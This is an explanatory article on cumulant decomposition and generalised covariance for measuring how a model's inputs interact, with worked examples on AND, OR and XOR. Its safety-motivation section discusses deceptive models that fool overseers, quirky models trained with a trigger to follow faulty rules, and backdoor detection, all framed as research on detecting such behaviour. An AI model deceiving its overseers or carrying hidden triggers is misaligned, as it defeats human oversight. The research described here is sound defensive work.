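# Cumulant decomposition of a model's expected output and the measurement of input interactions

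## What does it mean for two inputs of a model to interact?

Applied to a machine-learning model, cumulant decomposition splits the model's average output into a sum of terms, one for each way of sorting its inputs into groups. The average depends on how the model responds to each input and on which inputs tend to occur together, and the terms separate these contributions. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris gave the general formula in *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023). They did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and explained their reasons for it in a companion post on the Alignment Forum, *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (2023). Cumulants, which are much older, are statistics of random variables. The two simplest are the mean and the covariance.

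The problem belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Much of that work is attribution, in which a researcher picks a part of the input, or a component inside the network, and measures how much the output depends on it. MacLeod and colleagues wanted to make the same kind of measurement for a combination of parts. Doing so requires a little probability and some care with the word "interaction", which has two established meanings.

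### Inputs, distributions and a small example

Here, a model with two inputs is a function f(x, y) that returns a single number, such as the probability that a sentence is in French. The inputs might be two words of the sentence, two columns of a spreadsheet, or two signals inside a network. Capital X and Y stand for the inputs as random quantities, and lowercase x and y stand for particular values.

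The joint distribution of X and Y gives the probability of every pair of values (x, y). The marginal distribution of X gives the probability of each value of X, found by summing the joint probabilities over all values of Y. X and Y are independent if P(x, y) = P(x)P(y) for every pair, which means that knowing one does not change the distribution of the other. The expectation of f, written E[f], is its average output, with each possible input weighted by its probability.

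Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 and agree 80% of the time, with P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.4 and P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0.1. They could represent two words from the same sentence, with 1 for a French word and 0 for an English one. The words usually match because most sentences are in one language. We can apply four functions to these inputs. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") if exactly one is. The fourth function adds the inputs.

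| x | y | Joint probability | Product of the marginals | AND | OR | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The inputs X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If they were independent, P(1,1) would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is 0.4, so they are dependent.

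The joint expectation is the average output when X and Y are drawn together, as they occur in the data. AND outputs 1 only at (1,1), so its joint expectation is 0.40. The product expectation is the average output when X and Y are drawn separately from their marginal distributions. All four pairs then have probability 0.25, so the product expectation of AND is 0.25. The difference of 0.15, which MacLeod and colleagues call the generalised covariance, arises because X and Y are both 1 more often than they would be if drawn separately. The sum has a joint expectation of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 and a product expectation of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0, so its difference is zero even though the inputs are as dependent as before.

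### Non-additivity and dependence

In machine learning, "interaction" usually means the property of a function that distinguishes AND from the sum. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) defines two inputs as free of interaction when the model's joint response to them, averaged over any other inputs, has the additive form c + α(x) + β(y), a constant plus one function of each input. Any departure from that form counts as an interaction. In the paper's example table, raising one input from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the output in every row. When a single cell is changed so that the same step adds 60 in the last row, no choice of α and β can reproduce the table. The functions α and β need not be straight lines, so a model can be strongly curved in each input and still be additive.

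The definition extends beyond pairs. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang et al., 2021) counts any non-additive effect of several inputs on an outcome as an interaction, and gives the example of "not" and "good" in a film review. In the small example above, raising y from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum whether x is 0 or 1, but it adds 1 to AND when x is 1 and nothing when x is 0. So the sum is additive and AND is non-additive, whatever the probabilities.

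Other authors use "interaction" to describe the data. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* (Jakulin and Bratko, 2003) defines a two-way interaction between events as a joint distribution that cannot be described by assuming independence. In this sense, X and Y interact in the table whichever function takes them as inputs, and even if there is no model.

Non-additivity is a property of the model and dependence is a property of the data, so it is safer to give them separate names. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) makes the same distinction and shows that their effects on predictive power, the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of inputs accounts for, can cancel. In one case, the outcome is X₁ + X₂, and the inputs are independent with equal variance. Each input accounts for half of the variation,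 and both together account for all of it. In the other case, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Each input again accounts for exactly half of the variation, and the pair for all of it. The non-additive product term raises the pair's predictive power relative to the sum of the individual ones, and the dependence between the inputs lowers it by the same amount. The predictive power of each subset of inputs therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

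The difference between the joint and product expectations is nonzero only if the function is non-additive and the inputs are dependent, though it does not separate these two properties either. If the inputs are independent, their joint distribution is the product of their marginals, so the two expectations agree for every function. If the function is additive, its expectation is c + E[α(X)] + E[β(Y)], which depends only on the marginals, so the two expectations agree for every joint distribution.

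### Resample ablation

Researchers don't have a table of probabilities for a real network, so they replace part of the input, or an activation (a number that the network computes along the way), and observe the output. This is called ablation. Three common methods differ in the replacement they use. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average value over some set of examples, and resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen example.

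Zero is not necessarily a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for the model, since there is no reason to expect activations to rest there. In the small example, setting X to 0 fixes AND at 0 whatever Y is. Setting X to its mean is also a problem, because the mean is 0.5, a value that X never takes and for which AND is undefined.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which presents a method for testing explanations of network behaviour, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component does not matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the network would run just as well with the component deleted. Resampling removes that information by replacing the component's activation with its value on another, randomly chosen example, which is typical of the component but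 unconnected to the current example.

How much the choice of ablation matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a method for finding the components of a language model that a given prediction needs. When those components were replaced, the results for the three kinds of ablation differed by at most seven percentage points. When those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and in 3% under resampling. The higher figure is less informative because zeroing the rest of the network also removes whatever was counteracting the prediction, which makes the remaining components look better than they are.

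Resampling can also estimate the two expectations. If we repeatedly draw a random example and use its values of X and Y, the average output approaches the joint expectation. If we instead take X and Y from separate random examples, the average approaches the product expectation. Separate draws produce more of the combinations that are rare in the data. In the table, mismatched pairs make up 20% of the joint distribution and 50% of the separate draws. The difference is useful here because the comparison is meant to show what the dependence contributes, though for some other purposes it is an objection to resampling inputs separately.

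### Why one input at a time is not enough

The usual attribution score for an input is the actual output minus the average output after resampling that input alone. MacLeod and colleagues' post gives a simple case in which such scores fail. Suppose a classifier decides whether a sentence is in French. If we replace any one word of a reasonably long French sentence with a word from an English one, the classifier will still output "French" with very high probability, so every word scores close to zero. But if we replace all the words, the output changes completely. Because the words are redundant, someone who looked only at the single-word scores would think that nothing in the sentence matters.

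With two words, this classifier is OR. For the input (1,1), the table below shows how much the average output falls when we resample X, Y, or both together from a single random example. A negative number means the average output rises.

| Function | Output at (1,1) | Fall, X alone | Fall, Y alone | Total of the two | Fall, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
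| XOR | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For OR, the single-input scores are both zero, even though replacing both inputs turns the output off. For AND, the scores add up to more than the effect of replacing both, because replacing either input is already enough to turn the output off. The scores add up to exactly the effect of replacing both only for the sum.

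In XOR, the post's other example, even the sign of y's score depends on x. At (1,0) the output is 1 and changing y would lower it, so y gets a positive score. At (0,0) the output is 0 and changing y would raise it, so the same value of y gets a negative score. Averaging over x does not help. If X is a fair coin, the expected output is 0.5 whether y is 0 or 1, so y makes no difference on average. The same is true of x when averaging over y, even though the two inputs together completely determine the output.

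This matters in practice because most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour perturb each component in isolation, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They illustrate the problem with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping just one soldier, whichever it is, doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes both appear innocent. MacLeod and colleagues write that researchers who do not measure interactions "are assuming they are 0".

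### Where the idea came from

The 2023 decomposition grew out of Redwood Research's earlier work on testing explanations of networks. Causal scrubbing tests whether the expectation of a function over a dataset, such as a model's average error, stays the same under every replacement that a proposed explanation permits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) developed path patching into a general method for testing whether a behaviour depends only on certain routes through a network.

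Both methods turn questions about components into questions about inputs. Consider a small network with layers g and h, in which each layer adds its result to what it received. Its output is h(g(x) + x) + g(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Labelling each copy separately gives h(g(x₃) + x₂) + g(x₁) + x₀, a function of four inputs. Resampling x₃ alone cuts the route through both layers and leaves the other three intact. In a normal run the four copies are equal, and so completely dependent, which means that a researcher who replaces several of them must decide whether they should share a replacement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one replacement for all the routes that a hypothesis calls unimportant. Causal scrubbing uses one replacement for all the unimportant inputs to a given component, but a separate one for each component. Such choices matter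 to the extent that the output depends on two particular routes carrying values from the same example, which MacLeod and colleagues' paper offers a way to measure.

MacLeod and colleagues were motivated by safety. They imagine a developer who computes attributions for a model on data that people supervised thoroughly, then deploys the model. On new data, the attributions are a little higher for one input and a little lower for another. Some change is unavoidable if the model is to be useful in new situations, so the developer needs a way to tell harmless shifts from dangerous ones. They suggest checking for a novel interaction, a combination of inputs or components that matters jointly now but did not before, since this would be a difference in kind. They are particularly concerned about deception, because a model trying to fool its overseers might show a surprising interaction between the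 components that work out what the overseers will check.

The post calls the application to mechanistic anomaly detection a "potentially promising future direction" and reports no test of it. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that arise from unusual internal processing, judged against a set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. Results from that field are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when one kind of name appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when another kind did. Of the many detectors they tried, one ranked a faulty case above a normal one 94% of the time on average for one model and 79% for the other, where guessing would give 50%, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of their detectors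 used attribution scores, but only for one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) at a time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions instead, which measure whether two examples rely on the same model parameters. Neither paper directly tests whether novel interactions would give a useful warning.

Ryan Greenblatt led a broader, mostly unpublished effort at Redwood to explain small language models with cumulants. In January 2026, on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Shlegeris, Greenblatt said there had been something interesting in the effort but that it was "ultimately not the right approach". Greenblatt also recalled a project on detecting backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, while a model is running. The team began with elaborate methods that drew partly on causal scrubbing,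 but found that simple baselines did better.

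## How can covariance be extended from products to any function?

The generalised covariance takes its name from ordinary covariance, which measures whether two numerical quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. To calculate it, we subtract the mean from each quantity and average the product of the two deviations:

Cov[X,Y] = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

The product is positive when X and Y lie on the same side of their means and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term leaves E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which we can rearrange as

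E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov[X,Y].

In the example of the two words, E[XY] = 0.4 and each mean is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

MacLeod and colleagues read the rearranged equation as an explanation of E[XY]. E[X]E[Y] is a prediction from the two means, and the covariance is the error in that prediction. They call this prediction the best possible from the means, but that is true only by convention. If two inputs each equal 1 half the time, both could equal 1 in anywhere from 0% to 50% of cases. The predicted 25% is the figure for independent inputs. Independence is a natural default, but the size of the error depends on this choice.

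### Replacing the product

E[X]E[Y] is a product of two averages, but it is also the average of a single product. If we draw x and y separately, the average of xy is the sum of xy·P(x)P(y) over all pairs, and this sum factorises into E[X] times E[Y]. Covariance therefore compares two averages of the same function, xy. One is its joint expectation and the other is its product expectation. The same comparison makes sense for any function, so MacLeod and colleagues put f(x,y) in place of xy:

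K_f(X,Y) = (joint expectation of f) − (product expectation of f)

This is the generalised covariance, which MacLeod and colleagues also describe in their post as the average interaction. If we write K_f(X|Y) for the product expectation, with the bar separating inputs that come from separate draws, the model's expected output splits into two terms:

E[f(X,Y)] = K_f(X|Y) + K_f(X,Y)

When f is the product xy, this reduces to the covariance equation. The product expectation of xy depends only on the means of X and Y, but for a general f it depends on the whole marginal distribution of each input. The inputs no longer have to be numbers, because only the outputs of f are averaged, so X and Y can be words or images, which have no mean.

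For the four functions of the earlier example, the calculation gives these values:

| Function | Joint expectation | Product expectation | K_f(X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| XOR | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The value for AND is the ordinary covariance, because AND equals xy when the inputs are 0 or 1. OR has a negative value because French words tend to occur in the same sentence. Half of all the words are French in both real pairs and separate draws, but fewer of the real pairs contain at least one French word. XOR has a negative value because it outputs 1 only for mismatched words, which are rarer in real pairs than in separate draws.

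### Two binary inputs

The values in the table are all simple multiples of 0.15, and this holds for any function of two binary inputs. This is because the joint probability of each pair differs from the product of the marginals by +0.15 for (0,0) and (1,1), and by −0.15 for (0,1) and (1,0). The joint distribution and the product distribution have the same marginals, so if we arrange the four differences in a two-by-two grid, every row and column must add up to zero. The differences must therefore all be the same number, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. That number is P(1,1) − P(X=1)P(Y=1), which for inputs that are 0 or 1 equals E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance.

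K_f is the sum of f(x,y) times these differences, so

K_f(X,Y) = [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)] × Cov[X,Y].

The quantity in square brackets, the contrast, depends only on the model. It can be regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of raising x from 0 to 1 when y is 1, minus the same effect when y is 0. It is zero exactly when f is additive. The covariance depends only on the data, and for binary inputs it is zero exactly when they are independent. The generalised covariance is the product of the contrast, which measures non-additivity, and the covariance, which measures dependence. The contrast is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 0 for the sum, and multiplying these values by the covariance of 0.15 reproduces the table.

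We therefore cannot infer from K_f alone how strongly a model combines its inputs. A value of 0.15 could come from a contrast of 1 and a covariance of 0.15, or from a contrast of 3 and a covariance of 0.05. The sign is also ambiguous, because K_f is negative for OR here but would also be negative for AND if the two words tended to differ.

The formula also bears on the proposal to watch a deployed model for novel interactions. If a model has only these two inputs, its contrast is fixed once training ends, so any change in K_f between the supervised data and the new data comes from the data. A rise in K_f would therefore not show that the model had started to respond differently, since it could happen just because the two inputs had begun to occur together. The rise may still be worth an alarm, because a model can respond dangerously to a combination that its developers' data hardly ever contained.

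### Inputs with many values

With more than two values per input, one number no longer describes the dependence, and the single product becomes a sum of products. For continuous inputs it becomes an integral. Let H(x,y) be the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y, and let F(x) and G(y) be the corresponding probabilities for X and Y alone. These are called distribution functions. If f is smooth and the expectations exist,

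K_f(X,Y) = ∫∫ (∂²f/∂x∂y) · [H(x,y) − F(x)G(y)] dx dy.

The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is the rate at which the effect of x changes as y increases. It serves as the contrast over a very small rectangle of inputs. The bracket measures dependence at (x,y) as the excess probability that both inputs fall at or below those values.

The derivation is short if every value of X lies above some number x₀ and every value of Y above some y₀. We can then write f(x,y) as

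f(x,y₀) + f(x₀,y) − f(x₀,y₀) + (the integral of ∂²f/∂s∂t over s from x₀ to x and t from y₀ to y).

The terms before the integral form an additive function, so they drop out of K_f. In the integral, the derivative at a point (s,t) counts only if x exceeds s and y exceeds t. Averaging over inputs therefore weights that derivative by P(X>s, Y>t) for joint draws and by P(X>s)P(Y>t) for separate draws. These weights equal 1 − F(s) − G(t) + H(s,t) and 1 − F(s) − G(t) + F(s)G(t), so their difference is H(s,t) − F(s)G(t).

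If f is xy, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the formula becomes an identity for the ordinary covariance. Wassily Hoeffding discovered this identity in 1940, according to Rodríguez and Bárdossy in *Modeling of Multivariate Interactions through Their Manifestations and Low Dimensional Model Building*. Erich Lehmann later gave a simple proof, and Newman extended the identity to the covariance between a function of X and a function of Y, as Prakasa Rao recounts in *Rio-Type Inequality for the Expectation of Products of Random Variables*. In *Inequalities for Ek(X, Y) when the Marginals are Fixed*, Cambanis, Simons and Stout (1976) went beyond products to a wide class of functions of two variables. They wrote the expectation of such a function as a part that depends only on the marginals plus an integral involving H. Subtracting the same expression for independent inputs gives the formula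 above.

MacLeod and colleagues cite none of this work, and their paper's only reference is to the work on path patching. For two inputs, they mainly add the use of the difference as a measurement on a model. *A Multivariate Extension of Hoeffding's Lemma*, by Block and Fang, gives a version of Hoeffding's identity for three or more variables in terms of higher cumulants.

The derivative formula can fail when f has jumps or sharp bends, as neural networks can. Lo warns in *On Hoeffding's Covariance Lemma* that most published extensions of the identity to transformed variables overlook discontinuities and so do not hold in general. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x > a and y > b, and 0 otherwise. Its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the integral would give zero, but the correct value is P(X>a, Y>b) − P(X>a)P(Y>b), usually not zero. Cambanis and colleagues avoid the problem by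 using the contrast of every rectangle instead of a derivative. For this model, a rectangle has a non-zero contrast only if it contains the corner (a,b), so all the non-additivity is concentrated at that point.

A continuous function can cause the same problem. Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A network made only of these units and linear steps is linear within each of many regions, so its mixed derivatives are zero at almost every input. Yet such a network can compute max(0, x + y − 1), which equals AND when x and y are 0 or 1. This function's non-additivity comes entirely from its bend along the line x + y = 1. Estimating K_f from second derivatives at the data points would therefore give zero, while the difference between the two expectations would still be correct.

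### The sign of the term

For inputs that are 0 or 1, AND equals min(x, y), OR equals max(x, y), and XOR equals the distance |x − y|. The signs in the table still hold for these functions when x and y can be any real numbers. The contrast of min(x, y) is never negative, whichever rectangle we choose, and the same is true of xy and (x + y)². Economists call such functions supermodular and call their inputs complements, since raising one input has a larger effect when the other is high. For max(x, y) and |x − y|, the contrast is never positive.

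Cambanis and colleagues compared joint distributions with the same marginals. They showed that, under mild conditions, if one distribution function is at least as high as another at every point, every supermodular function has at least as high an expectation under the first. Tchen (1980) independently reached a similar result in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*. If we take the product of the marginals as the lower distribution, it follows that the generalised covariance K_f cannot be negative for a supermodular f when H(x,y) is at least F(x)G(y) everywhere. This condition means that low values tend to go with low values, whatever cut-offs we choose. Meyer and Strulovici (2011) explain in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions* that the converse of the comparison also holds for two variables. If every supermodular function has at least as high an expectation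 under one distribution as under another, the first distribution function is at least as high at every point.

The rule does not apply when the contrast is positive for some rectangles and negative for others. Cambanis and colleagues give an example with X and Y each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the function (x − ½)²(y − ½)². The function's expectation is 1/80 both when Y always equals X and when Y always equals 1 − X, compared with 1/144 when X and Y are independent. The generalised covariance is therefore 1/180 in both dependent cases, although the ordinary covariance is 1/12 in the first and −1/12 in the second. So a positive K_f for an unknown model is not evidence that its inputs rise and fall together.

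### Which properties of covariance carry over?

K_f is linear in f because both expectations in its definition are linear, so a model with output a·f + b·g, for constants a and b, has generalised covariance a·K_f + b·K_g. For example, the outputs of AND and OR add up to x + y for every pair of inputs, and their generalised covariances, +0.15 and −0.15, add up to zero, which is the generalised covariance of x + y. When a network's output is a sum of contributions from several components, a researcher can calculate K_f for each contribution and add the results. Linearity also means that adding any function of x alone or of y alone to the output leaves K_f unchanged.

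A non-linear change to the output can change whether the generalised covariance is zero. The sum x + y has a generalised covariance of zero, but its square has a contrast of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the square's generalised covariance on the same data is 0.30. Cambanis and colleagues use the squared sum in an example with two fair bits. Its mean is 2 if the bits are always equal and 1.5 if they are independent. The difference of 0.5 is the contrast of 2 times the covariance of 0.25.

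This matters for language models because they compute a score for each possible next word and then convert the scores into probabilities with a non-linear function. Two inputs may have purely additive effects on the scores and still have a non-zero K_f for a probability, so a value of K_f means little unless the researcher says which output it refers to.

Rescaling an input also affects K_f and covariance differently. Doubling X doubles its covariance with Y, but MacLeod and colleagues point out that this is due to the distributive property of multiplication and fails for other functions. A model that outputs 1 when x + y is at least 2 computes AND on inputs of 0 or 1, and K_f = 0.15 in the running example. If we double X before passing it to this model, the total reaches 2 whenever X was 1, regardless of Y. The output then depends only on X, so K_f falls to zero even though the covariance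 doubles to 0.30. Adding 1 to X instead leaves the covariance unchanged but turns the model into OR and changes K_f to −0.15.

These changes alter what the model receives. If we only record an input in different units, and rewrite f so that each case still has the same output, K_f does not change at all. Ordinary covariance and correlation lack this stability. Meyer and Strulovici show the problem with two variables that can each be low, medium or high, and two joint distributions with the same marginals:

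| Distribution | Four equally likely pairs |
|---|---|
| A | (low, medium), (medium, low), (medium, medium), (high, high) |
| B | (low, low), (medium, medium), (medium, high), (high, medium) |

A has the higher correlation if "medium" is coded as a number below the midpoint of "low" and "high", and B does if the number is above the midpoint. Two people who coded the same survey answers as 1, 2, 4 and as 1, 3, 4 could therefore rank the distributions differently. K_f needs no such coding, because the model's outputs determine how much each step between levels matters.

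K_f also has no counterpart to variance. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance, which is never negative. The corresponding case for K_f is when a researcher gives two routes through a network their own copies of the same input. K_f is then the average of f when the copies are equal, minus its average when they come from separate examples. If f is XOR and the input is a fair bit, K_f is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The correlation coefficient divides covariance by standard deviations to get a number between −1 and 1. Without a non-negative variance, we cannot do the same for K_f, so it stays in the units of the output.

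Another way to judge the size of K_f is to compare it with the most extreme value that any function with the same output range could have on the same data. In the two-word example, matched pairs have 0.30 more probability under joint draws than under separate draws, so no model whose output lies between 0 and 1 can have a K_f beyond ±0.30. XOR reaches this limit. A third way is to keep the model and vary the dependence between the inputs. Cambanis and colleagues showed that the expectation of a supermodular function is highest when the inputs are in the same order, with the highest values of one paired with the highest of the other, and lowest when they are in opposite orders. With the example's marginals, K_f for AND must therefore lie between −0.25 and +0.25, so the observed 0.15 is 60% of the maximum.

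### What does a value of zero mean?

For two binary inputs, a value of zero leaves open whether the model is additive or the inputs are independent.

XOR with two independent fair bits shows how much a zero can leave out. The joint and product expectations are both 0.5, so K_f = 0. But we can write XOR as

½ − 2(x − ½)(y − ½),

which has no separate contribution from x or from y. The output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25, and all of that variance comes from the product term. By the usual standard of statistics, which asks how much of the variation in an output single inputs can account for, this function is nothing but interaction. Slight dependence hardly helps: with a covariance of 0.01, K_f would be −0.02.

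Researchers can easily create this situation by generating test prompts from a template and choosing a name and a place independently for each one. The generalised covariance K_f of name and place is then zero for every possible model, including one that responds in a special way to a particular name in a particular place, so it gives no information about the model. Such a dataset is still useful for many other experiments.

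If at least one input has three or more values, K_f can also be zero for a non-additive model with dependent inputs, because positive and negative contributions cancel. The standard example is f = xy with X symmetric about zero and Y = X². Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inputs are dependent because X determines Y, and f is non-additive because its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. Yet E[XY] = E[X³] = 0 and E[X]E[Y] = 0 × ⅔ = 0, so K_f is zero. In the integral formula, for y between 0 and 1, the dependence term H(x,y) − F(x)G(y) is −1/9 when x is between −1 and 0, and +1/9 when x is between 0 and 1. These regions have equal area, and the term is zero elsewhere, so the integral is zero. Large values of Y occur with both low and high values of X, and their effects on the average of xy cancel.

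A defender of K_f can reply that it measures only how much the inputs' occurring together changes the mean output. MacLeod and colleagues write that a zero means the joint distribution contains no information about the expected output beyond what the marginals provide. On this reading both zeros are correct, because drawing the two inputs from separate examples would not change the average output of XOR on independent bits, or of xy when Y = X².

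The reply is sound, and the narrower question is sometimes the relevant one. Suppose a model has only two inputs, and a causal scrubbing hypothesis allows a researcher to resample them separately instead of together. K_f then equals the tested expectation when the inputs are resampled together minus its value when they are resampled separately. But K_f alone is not enough to determine whether a model combines two inputs at all.

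Choosing a different output can reveal some of what the mean misses. In the example with Y = X², we can apply K_f to the square of the output, x²y². Its joint expectation is 2/3 and its product expectation is 4/9, so K_f is 2/9. The mean output is zero in both cases, so these expectations are the output's variances, and the dependence increases the variance without changing the mean. No choice of output reveals the interaction in XOR on independent bits, because drawing the bits together and drawing them separately produce the same distribution. To find that interaction, we have to compare the model's outputs at particular inputs.

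## How does the expected output split when there are three or more inputs?

Two inputs can be drawn together or separately, which gives two expectations and two terms. With three inputs there are five options. All three can come from one example, each can come from its own example, or two can come from one example and the third from another, which can happen in three ways. Each option is a partition, a division of the inputs into non-overlapping groups called blocks, with a separate example for each block.

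As before, a bar marks separate draws rather than conditioning, so X,Y|Z is the partition with X and Y in one block and Z in another. E_f(X,Y|Z) is the average output under this partition, E_f(X,Y,Z) is the joint expectation, and E_f(X|Y|Z) is the product expectation. MacLeod and colleagues assign a term K_f to each partition so that the terms add up to the joint expectation. They took the pattern from cumulants, which do this when f is the product of its inputs.

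### Cumulants

The cumulant of one variable is its mean, κ(X) = E[X], and the cumulant of two is their covariance, κ(X,Y) = Cov[X,Y]. The covariance equation from the previous section then reads E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y), with one product of cumulants for each partition of the two variables. The same pattern for three variables is

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

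We already know everything here except the last term, so the equation defines κ(X,Y,Z). Solving it gives

κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[YZ] − E[Y]E[XZ] − E[Z]E[XY] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

The equation for four variables then defines κ(X,Y,Z,W), and so on.

Many textbooks instead take the logarithm of the moment generating function, which for one variable is E[exp(θX)], and define cumulants from the coefficients in the logarithm's power series. *Cumulants from Möbius inversion* (2015), a set of notes on a 1983 paper by the statistician Terry Speed, proves that the two definitions agree. The logarithm makes it easy to see that if the variables split into two independent groups, any cumulant that mixes the groups is zero. The generating function is then a product of one factor per group, so its logarithm is a sum in which no term contains variables from both.

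### From products to any function

For a general f, MacLeod and colleagues define K_f recursively:

1. For a block with a single input, K_f is the average of f over that input.
2. For a partition with several blocks, we pick any block and calculate K_f for it while holding the other inputs fixed. The result is a function of those other inputs, and we apply the remaining blocks to it in the same way.
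3. For the partition with just one block, K_f is whatever remains of the joint expectation after we subtract all the other terms.

With three inputs, the partition X|Y|Z needs three averages in a row, so K_f(X|Y|Z) is the product expectation. For X,Y|Z, we first average over Z to get g(x,y) = E[f(x,y,Z)] and then take the generalised covariance of g:

K_f(X,Y|Z) = E_f(X,Y|Z) − E_f(X|Y|Z)

K_f(X,Z|Y) = E_f(X,Z|Y) − E_f(X|Y|Z)

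K_f(Y,Z|X) = E_f(Y,Z|X) − E_f(X|Y|Z)

Subtracting these three terms and the product expectation from the joint expectation leaves

K_f(X,Y,Z) = E_f(X,Y,Z) − E_f(X,Y|Z) − E_f(X,Z|Y) − E_f(Y,Z|X) + 2E_f(X|Y|Z).

The paper also gives these five formulas as a matrix, but it mislabels the last row as K_f(X|Y|Z). The coefficients in that row are those of K_f(X,Y,Z).

If f is the product xyz, then K_f(X,Y|Z) is κ(X,Y)κ(Z), and the other terms reduce to products of cumulants in the same way. MacLeod and colleagues therefore call the terms generalised cumulant products, although for most functions a term does not factorise into one number per block.

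A pairwise term can be zero even when x and y combine non-additively at every value of z, because K_f(X,Y|Z) averages over Z before it compares the two ways of drawing X and Y. For example, suppose the contrast between x and y is positive when z is 1 and negative by the same amount when z is 0. If Z is a fair bit, the two contrasts cancel, so the average function g is additive and K_f(X,Y|Z) is zero.

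Four inputs have fifteen partitions but need only one new kind of calculation, for two blocks of two. For X,Y|Z,W, we take the generalised covariance in X and Y at fixed z and w, then the generalised covariance of the result in Z and W:

K_f(X,Y|Z,W) = E_f(X,Y|Z,W) − E_f(X,Y|Z|W) − E_f(X|Y|Z,W) + E_f(X|Y|Z|W)

Starting with Z and W gives the same four expectations. Suppose X and Y are two words from one sentence and Z and W are two words from an unrelated sentence, with each pair distributed as in the running example. Let f be AND, which now outputs 1 only if all four words are French. The formula gives 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.0625 = 0.0225, which is the square of 0.15, the covariance within each pair.

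### Three-way dependence without pairwise dependence

Let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z be X XOR Y. Any two of these inputs are independent, but together they determine the third. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) uses the same triple with values of 1 and −1, where Z is the product of X and Y. If the model is the AND of all three inputs, its output is always 0, because Z is 0 whenever X and Y are both 1.

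Sejdinovic and colleagues also give a contrasting distribution, in which (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) each have probability 0.2 and the other six combinations each have 0.1. These inputs could be three words from one sentence. Any two of them agree 60% of the time, so each pair has a covariance of 0.05. The table shows AND applied to both distributions.

| Partition | Expectation, Z = X XOR Y | K_f | Expectation, three words | K_f |
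|---|---|---|---|---|
| X\|Y\|Z | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| X,Y\|Z | 1/8 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| X,Z\|Y | 1/8 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Y,Z\|X | 1/8 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| X,Y,Z | 0 | −1/8 | 0.200 | 0 |

In each case the terms add up to the joint expectation. With the XOR data, a researcher who measured no interactions beyond pairs would predict an average output of 1/8, but the true value is 0. With the three words, the pairwise terms account for the whole difference between the joint and product expectations.

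MacLeod and colleagues hope that for real models many terms will be zero or negligible, leaving a few to explain the average output. The second dataset fits this pattern. In the first, however, the negligible terms are not the ones with the largest blocks, so block size is not always a guide to which terms can be ignored.

### Refinement

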